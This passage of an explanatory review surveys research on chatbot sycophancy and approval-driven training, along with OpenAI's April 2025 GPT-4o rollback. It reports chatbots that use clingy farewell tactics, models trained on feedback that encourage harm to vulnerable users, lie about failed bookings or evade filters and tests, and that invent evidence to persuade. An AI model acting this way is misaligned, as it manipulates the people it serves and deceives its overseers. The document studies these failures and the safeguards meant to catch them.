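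The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot replied with a kind goodbye or one of five tactics copied from the apps, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same five tactics or a plain goodbye. They imagined that they used the app and rated from 0 to 100 whether they would stop using it and whether they would speak badly of it.

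| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
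| Begs, saying it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Grabbing and begging made many want to quit and warn others. Hinting that the chatbot had something more to say kept people six times as long as an ordinary goodbye, without making them more willing to leave the app or criticise it, although they rated the hint as more manipulative. They noticed something but did not act on it, so correction failed at the third step.

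In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hint were more curious than those who got an ordinary goodbye, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. Enjoyment therefore does not explain why they stayed. Whether the earlier chat lasted 5 or 15 minutes made no difference, so the hint's effect did not depend on an established attachment.

Anger also increased the number of messages, because some people wrote back to tell the chatbot off, but it did not increase the time they stayed. Of the people who kept writing after the chatbot's manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. A company that measured engagement by messages would count these replies as a success.

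After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy and possessive, and one compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide. If companies responded only to complaints like these, they would drop the begging and grabbing but keep the hint, which kept people chatting longest and drew no measurable penalty.

The figures are better for comparing tactics than for forecasting how many customers would leave. The people who rated the app had never used it, and even after a plain goodbye their intention to stop using it averaged 46 out of 100. The participants who chatted had no history with the character and had to stay for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The audit also can't show how the apps came to behave this way. Apps with advertising and paid extras earn more when people stay longer, but a character's lines may come from its script, the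 underlying model's training or the user who created it.

### Weeks of use

People might tire of an agreeable chatbot with practice, but a single session can't show whether they do. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose topics where easy support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

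The agreeable chatbot kept its appeal over the three weeks. Its users felt better understood than the other groups from the start, and that feeling grew. They also rated their conversations as more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral chatbot.

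The agreeable chatbot's greater appeal did not bring greater benefits. Compared with the neutral group, its users felt no better understood by other people and were no more open to the possibility of being wrong. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. This difference is weaker evidence than the lack of benefit because it is small and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. Still, users who compared how well the chatbot and their friends understood them would have had no reason to complain about the chatbot.

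*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives more support to the idea that the appeal fades. This month-long trial compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The first lifted people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more, but the lift shrank with each session, and after a month the relationship-seeking AI had made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health. If people use a chatbot mainly because it cheers them up, some may stop using it when that effect fades. The company would then lose customers without learning that anything was wrong with the advice.

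In the Stanford experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people often took neutral answers as approval. In the three-week trial, users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people, in which one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a neutral conversation did. So part of the difference in the Stanford experiments probably arose because criticism made people less sure of themselves. Flattery's own effect on self-righteousness may be smaller than the headline figures, though a flattered person who has behaved badly still misses criticism that might have led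 to an apology.

Neither trial shows whether people would leave such a product. Participants in the three-week trial earned a bonus for completing every session, and 84% of those with a chatbot did, but an ordinary user who is bored or uneasy can stop. The chatbot in that trial also kept no memory between conversations. Many commercial products remember their users, which may strengthen attachment.

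### Warnings

A warning could point out sycophancy that people do not notice for themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real quarrel with a chatbot that treated their conduct as justified. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

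The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But warned participants were about as sure that they were in the right, and as reluctant to make amends, as those who saw no label. Ibrahim and colleagues mention separate work on political conversations, where warnings also did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused.

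The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from the stronger warnings. Before it began, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The data are consistent with the stronger warnings having reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. The fullest warning increased willingness to make amends by at most 0.09 standard deviations.

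A warning alerts users to the manipulation and gives them much of the information they need to trace its source. In this experiment, warned participants were also less keen to return to the chatbot, a small step towards acting. The company would lose business as a result, but the people who kept using the chatbot would be almost as easy to sway as before. The labels also didn't change participants' feeling of being understood and cared for, which may be how the influence works. Participants answered minutes after reading a banner on a chatbot they had just started using, and people who see the same banner every day may stop reading it.

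People can know about a bias without knowing how much to correct for it. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that she was right in a quarrel, and thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be honest or to agree with everybody. An honest chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong. If the chatbot agrees, she should become about 69% sure, even though she suspects flattery. But if it does agree with everybody, its answer gave her no information about who was right.

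*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of a Bayesian user, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot can on average make such a user more likely to spiral into a false belief, even if she fully knows its strategy. The paper also cites several studies of real users who detected sycophancy. Some became more sceptical, while others considered the behaviour valid or even welcome. One participant described the chatbot as manipulative, "just not in a bad way".

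### Choosing between chatbots

Market correction requires customers to prefer a franker product when they can compare it with a flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 500 people, who had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

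The remaining 45% chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot. In Hirschman's account, alert customers are how companies learn that a product has got worse, and 45% is more than enough to supply them. But these participants could try all three versions within minutes, which users of a commercial chatbot rarely can.

People rejected extra flattery in an experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The experiment gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a pool of 30, such as dividing money between a savings account and shares, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of three dollars to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was either a standard version that imitated products like ChatGPT or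 a more sycophantic version instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning. About 62% of the standard version's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% of the sycophantic version's.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out that choice for a random 1% of participants, so it could have real consequences. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. The third step of correction worked here as optimists expect, without anyone warning participants or telling them what the researchers had changed.

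After using the standard chatbot, people who had started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 of a standard deviation closer together than people who decided alone, and their answers were more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic version removed most of that moderating effect but did not make choices more extreme than deciding alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart, overlooking how much useful information such a chatbot can still give.

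This is strong evidence against the idea that customers will demand ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They found that the standard version was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy had not clearly risen over time. They suggest that current products may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, a company would lose approval if it suddenly made its model more flattering, but customers would not push it to reduce flattery below the usual level.

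The findings that people preferred agreement are compatible with such a limit, because those researchers compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral or critical one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of agreement with more of it. Their tasks also differed from describing a quarrel. Someone who forecasts a company's earnings for a bonus has a reason to want the arguments against her first idea, while someone describing a quarrel has his own conduct to defend and isn't scored. The 30 tasks did include moral choices, and the standard chatbot moderated those too, but none of the tasks required people to admit that they had treated a friend badly.

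The evidence that people prefer AI that agrees with them is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. The Stanford study, the three-week trial and the warning experiment share several authors and rely largely on versions of one model, GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann used both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, but their conversations lasted no more than four minutes. Participants also earned a bonus if their messages were engaged and on topic, which may have made them more attentive than someone asking a chatbot for advice in everyday life.

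Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer anyone a chatbot less agreeable than the standard one, so their experiment can't show whether customers would reward a company for making one. Researchers could test this by giving people both the standard and the less agreeable chatbot for money decisions and personal quarrels, then letting them keep using whichever they preferred without paying them to return.

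## Experiments on models trained to win user approval

In the experiments above, researchers chose how agreeable each chatbot would be. When a company trains on users' reactions, the model instead learns what pleases them, and their reactions may no longer show the company which version is better. The company can also use standard tests, its own reviewers and the model's written reasoning, but according to the slow-failure claim, these will mislead it too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and checked whether such safeguards revealed what the chatbots had learned.

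### Learning from thumbs-up clicks

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training and gave almost no harmful answers. Other language models played the users. Each round of training had three stages:

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users, whose opening messages came from a pool of 128,000 invented situations.
2. The simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers kept the best-rated and worst-rated conversations as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples.
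3. They trained the chatbot to answer more like the thumbs-up examples and less like the thumbs-down ones, then sent the new version back to the users.

Most preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up button rates only one answer at a time. The experiments therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, the kind of data consumer products collect. The researchers trained until approval stopped rising and kept the version with the highest approval, as they thought a company would.

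| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Help with a booking | Good news, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To claim success, talk them out of the trip or ignore the failure |
| Advice on a risky act, such as trying smoking | Later messages, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To play down the risks so that more of them went ahead |
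| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, although nobody had shown the chatbot an example of it. A model's answers vary at random, so some will be slightly more lenient than others about a user's drinking. If those answers get a thumbs-up, training makes leniency more common, and the next round contains answers that are even more lenient.

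The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they call the simulated reactions in the risky-act setting unrealistic. The results therefore show what training on approval can produce in a small model with simulated users, but they provide little evidence of how often commercial products behave this way. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training, so the effect was not limited to one model.

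### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Many people who ask for help with a drinking problem would object to a chatbot that told them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in their therapy setting into two groups. A minority rewarded harmful encouragement and had descriptions implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded sound advice and had descriptions implying that they made their own decisions.

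Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to give everyone else responsible advice. Treating the two groups differently is the only way to maximize approval, because each rewards a different answer. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible share shrank, and it persisted when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility.

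An example with invented numbers shows how this would look to a company. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations, all rated, and 2% are with susceptible users. After an update, approval rises from 40% to 90% among those users and stays at 70% among everyone else.

| Users | Conversations | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 68,600 (70%) | 68,600 (70%) |
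| All | 100,000 | 69,400 (69.4%) | 70,400 (70.4%) |

Average approval rises by one percentage point, and all of the gain comes from the 2% of conversations in which the chatbot has learned to do harm. In an A/B test with 100,000 conversations on each version, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 0.4 points, so the company would have solid statistical evidence that the update was an improvement.

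Breaking the figures down by type of user would not help, because approval among susceptible users has risen by 50 points and would look like the update's greatest success. The company would also learn little from departures and complaints, because the users alert enough to object get good advice.

Reading conversations would work better. If the 1,000 extra approvals all went to harmful answers, those answers appear in 1% of conversations, and a reviewer who reads 300 at random, which takes a few days, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer who recognises only one harmful answer in ten would need to read about 3,000 conversations to have the same chance of catching one. Reviewers would easily recognise encouragement to drink but could miss the absence of a warning, as in the tenant's case.

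### Tests and repairs that gave false comfort

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two published sycophancy tests and one test of toxic language. Scores often stayed the same as before this training, even when every simulated user had rewarded harm. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original model. The researchers compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Here the cue was a susceptible user, and general tests don't include such users.

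The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The models' scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a company relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the fix had worked.

Another repair worked somewhat better. A second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations with harmful answers before the chatbot could learn from them. None of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller discovers a false booking at the airport at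 the latest, but someone who has been put off a trip has no obvious reason to complain.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful answers. Training only on the borderline cases that the filter let through was enough to cause this.

Some developers also hope to catch manipulation by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. They had not trained on the reasoning, and they warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A careful reader could still find some evidence of manipulation in it, because it often discussed steering or deceiving users for their own benefit.

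AI judges could identify overt harm in the therapy and political conversations but often missed subtler harm in the other two settings. Detecting harm this way also requires conversations like those the model trained on, which usually only the company has. A regulator testing the finished product from outside would have to guess which users to imitate.

A later experiment offers slightly more support for general tests. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct act as a therapist for simulated users and trained it on the conversations those users rated most satisfying. They varied the share of users who held harmful views, then ran DeceptionBench, which compares a model's answers with its own reasoning and beliefs. The model gave deceptive answers 26.9% of the time before training and 27.9% after training with no harmful users. The rate was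 30.5% when 10% of users were harmful, 28.8% at 20%, 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%.

The change therefore showed up in the test, but only as a modest, uneven rise. The sycophancy score also rose without any harmful users, from 14.0% to 23.3%. The published percentages fit a set of about 43 questions, so that rise is about four answers and could easily be chance. A company that saw a result like the one at 10% might reasonably treat it as noise.

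### When raters can't check the answer

Experiments with simulated users are cheap and avoid harming real people, but simulated users may be easier to please than humans. Paid human raters should be harder to manipulate than users in one respect, because users tell the model about themselves, while the model usually has no information about the individual rater who will score its answer. The model can still learn what fools raters in general.

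Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 45 people. One group read a question about a long passage, along with a model's answer and its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The other group, students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They assessed two small models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing.

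| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | Wrong answers that people accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, signal trained on public chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, signal trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, signal based on two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

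Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests people thought to run. The programmers spent slightly longer on its code than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and made more mistakes.

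Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for signs of deceit in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained to win user approval. A safeguard that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that emerges by accident.

The study would be strong evidence for the slow-failure claim, since the people judging the models became less accurate while their approval rose, but its set-up has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer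 correctly, only to argue more plausibly. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

They then repeated the reading experiment with a newer model, the full passages and a few smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They re-ran only the version trained on public chatbot votes and did not repeat the part with human judges. The original researchers told them that the judges' limited information was a deliberate part of the design.

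Carroll makes this criticism despite having co-led the experiments with simulated users, which support the worry about manipulation. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how much misleading behavior normal training produces. They also expect feedback from paid raters to have different effects from feedback from users.

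Their correction strengthens the optimists' case where the person or program giving the reward can check the answer. In the repaired experiment, being right was the easiest way to score well. The broken experiment may be closer to what happens when a user asks for advice he can't check. The tenant who rates the praise of his letter has as little information about eviction law as the reward model had about the passage. The comparison is imperfect, because the model in the experiment also lacked the facts, whereas a chatbot may have the facts about the law and still learn that mentioning them lowers approval.

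### Training for warmth

Companies also shape a chatbot's personality directly, without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied how this affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

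This training didn't use approval, so the study doesn't test approval-driven manipulation. But it does show that friendliness, which approval can reward, may come with more errors. On questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points describes gaps larger than this average. The gap was 11 points when the user's message also contained a mistaken belief, and 11.9 points when the user said he was sad without stating any belief.

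A warm tone alone did not make replies more persuasive in the Stanford experiments. But the *Nature* study suggests that training a model to be warm may also change the content of its replies, even if every training example was meant to preserve that content.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest one scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only these checks would have detected a problem in only one of the five models.

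Ibrahim and colleagues then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The change in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have caused the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Real systems may do better or worse than these models. Companies use more elaborate training and may correct for such errors, and messages that combine sadness, a mistaken belief and a factual question could be rare. But companion apps may train on conversations far more emotional than those in this study.

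### Measuring sycophancy and training it down

The *Nature* study also supports the optimists, because its test for sycophancy is easy to run. The researchers asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong guess attached, such as that the capital of France is probably London. The additional errors on the second version measure the model's sycophancy. The warm models were weakest when the researchers added a sentence about the user's mood. Any company could run such a test before each release, and outsiders could run it on a finished product.

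The test's main limitation is that testers must guess which sentence to add. Sadness was a sensible guess, but in the simulated therapy setting, a personality that only 2% of users had triggered the harmful advice. The test also needs questions with known answers, so it is less useful for studying quarrels between friends, where agreement changed people's behaviour most in the earlier experiments.

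Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models suggests that sycophancy isn't growing across the industry, but doesn't show how to reduce it. The best recent figures on reducing bad behaviour come from a related problem, training models to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) used records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family played the prosecutor, a larger one played a juror, and the prosecutor earned reward for raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when the prosecutor made something up.

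Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Against a sceptical juror who initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, the smallest prosecutor raised that figure by 49 points before training and by 86 points afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

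Wei and colleagues compared several remedies:

- **Telling the model which tactics were acceptable** reduced misleading and coercive tactics by 6–14% before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. The model's reasoning showed that it knew which tactics were forbidden, and it used them anyway.
- **Teaching it to spot invented evidence** made it almost perfect at doing so and barely changed how it behaved as a prosecutor.
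- **Subtracting reward for each bad tactic** cut such tactics by 55–57%. The cut was 61–72% when the model had first trained on honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

The penalties also limited the gains in persuasiveness. The penalised models became only 26–49% more persuasive, while the smallest unpenalised model had gained about 75%. If models were trained for approval instead, a similar trade-off would mean that the more honest chatbot scored lower with users, and a company would have to accept the lower score to keep the penalties. The penalties reduced threats and pressure more than they reduced distortion of the facts, which is harder for users to notice.

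The measured reduction may overstate the remedy's effect. The same Qwen model played the juror, decided during training which tactics to penalise, and later counted the tactics that remained. If the prosecutor had learned to mislead in ways this model could not recognise, the count would still have fallen. The booking chatbot did something similar when it moved from lying to gentle discouragement under its filter. Wei and colleagues could test the remedy more strictly by having people, or a judge not used in training, count the tactics.

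In the experiment, invented claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false than earlier ones. This is encouraging for checkers, because in this setting the harm became more visible as it grew. But the model became worse at recognising these claims, particularly when asked while still in the role of prosecutor. A company that used its newest model to check that model's own answers would have chosen the worst available judge, and would have caught more with a copy saved before training began.

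## The April 2025 rollback of the sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. As in the experiments with simulated users, the model had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had also relied on users' reactions when it decided to release the update. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many of them complained.

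### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

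Users soon posted many screenshots on X and Reddit. In one that VentureBeat (2025) describes, ChatGPT said that a joke business selling excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised that person's clarity and self-trust. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a user who told ChatGPT that it had become sycophantic. ChatGPT replied that noticing this was a sign of unusual self-awareness. Several of these people were deliberately testing the product and knew what a sensible answer would look like.

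OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The switch took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

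### Several small changes at once

OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer explanation, which it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

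Changes that look harmless individually can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that β = 2 in the training formula of Shapira and colleagues, and that a model flatters in 30% of its answers before this training stage. Suppose also that flattering answers score 0.6 points less than candid ones, because the main signal penalises them more than the other signals reward them. Training then cuts the flattering share to 11%. If one change raises the score of flattering answers by 0.25 points, the penalty falls to 0.35 points and training still cuts the share, to 18%. Three such changes together turn the penalty into a bonus of 0.15 points, and training raises the share from 30% to 37%.

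OpenAI evaluates the combined model before release, so its staff could have seen the total effect if one of their tests had measured flattery.

Training on users' choices was not new. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites people who worked on the training as saying that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. They also said that colleagues credited the model with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users. According to another Journal report, quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the method was known internally as "local user preference optimization", and early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

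User preference also helped decide which versions OpenAI released. In August 2024 the company announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but said it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed. The April 2025 update therefore added another approval signal to a model that OpenAI had already trained and selected for approval. Rolling back the update could remove the new signal but not the effects of the earlier training and selection.

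### What the checks found before launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update. Most of the table below comes from OpenAI's own account. The rest comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | Result before launch | Why it did not stop the release |
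|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Generally good, including on behaviour | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidate versions | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and came back more often | It counted approval and use, which flattery can raise |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the users' reactions |

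OpenAI had the knowledge to build a test for sycophancy, but its release process didn't include one. Its rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. A rival, Anthropic, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The two accounts differ on what the expert testers said. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. The remedy depends on how much the testers knew. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if they had only a vague unease, but it needed someone with the authority to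 stop the launch if they had already identified the fault.

The A/B result is strong evidence that a bad product can score well on approval data, but weaker evidence that users liked the flattery itself. The test compared whole versions, and the new one also changed memory and problem-solving in ways users may have liked. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment reacted badly to extra flattery on its own. However, OpenAI's teams concluded after the rollback that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

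Employees also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the version daily. This weakens OpenAI's first explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, because daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up rating and it also favored that version. The published accounts don't give the length of the test, so novelty may have inflated the result.

After the launch, users compared screenshots, wrote absurd prompts to see what the model would praise, and shared the results, none of which the A/B test had recorded. The loudest critics may also have been a minority. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A that some users had enjoyed the model's outgoing personality, while others found it cringeworthy. The A/B test could therefore have measured the average user's preference accurately and still been a poor basis for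 deciding whether to release the update.

### What the quick reversal is worth

The optimists have a good case here. Within two days of the full release, complaints had helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw a version that had scored well on its own metrics. This happened without a court, a regulator or a large loss of customers forcing the decision. OpenAI then published an unusually detailed account of its mistake. People also understood the problem well enough to fix it themselves, so the stage Christiano describes, when fixes become too complicated for people, had not arrived. The expert testers' unease had been justified, which suggests that giving such judgements more weight when they conflict with the metrics would be an easy improvement.

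But the fault was unusually easy to see. Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to flatter users more skilfully. The episode can't confirm that forecast, but the clumsiness he described made this correction easy. The praise was absurd and arrived overnight, so users could connect the change with a new version. If the same amount of flattery had been added in six small steps, each version would have differed little from the one before.

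Expert testers would have the same difficulty. They noticed the model's odd manner because that was what they knew best, and they would have been less likely to spot a missing legal warning, like the one the tenant never got.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The version that OpenAI restored appears to have been sycophantic too, though less so, which allows a comparison with milder sycophancy. OpenAI described it as having more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the late March 2025 update, and the Wall Street Journal report that To Vima reprinted also gives a March version, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names one from November 2024. March is more likely, because OpenAI said in its release notes that it had reverted "the most recent update", and the entry before April's is dated 27 March.

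Altman suggested that the trouble had started earlier, saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose the March version because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. This fits Shah's point about flawed but useful systems. The March version may also have seemed balanced next to the April one, just as the ordinary articles in the news example seemed balanced next to the very slanted ones.

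Later measurements by OpenAI support this view. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two on prompts that might draw out sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% lower with GPT-5 for free users and 75% lower for paying users. By OpenAI's own test, the model that stayed in service after the rollback was almost three times as sycophantic as one the company could build a few months later.

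OpenAI had changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that remained after the rollback, but acknowledged that such changes affect answers less than further training does. Its release notes, which may be incomplete, list no retraining against sycophancy before GPT-5 arrived. The only other change they list to the model in that period concerned image generation.

The correction lag therefore depends on which fault one counts. The table lists 27 March as the start of the milder sycophancy, a cautious choice because earlier versions may have had it too.

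| Fault | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conspicuous flattery of the April update | 24 April 2025 | Rollback complete, 29 April 2025 | About 5 days |
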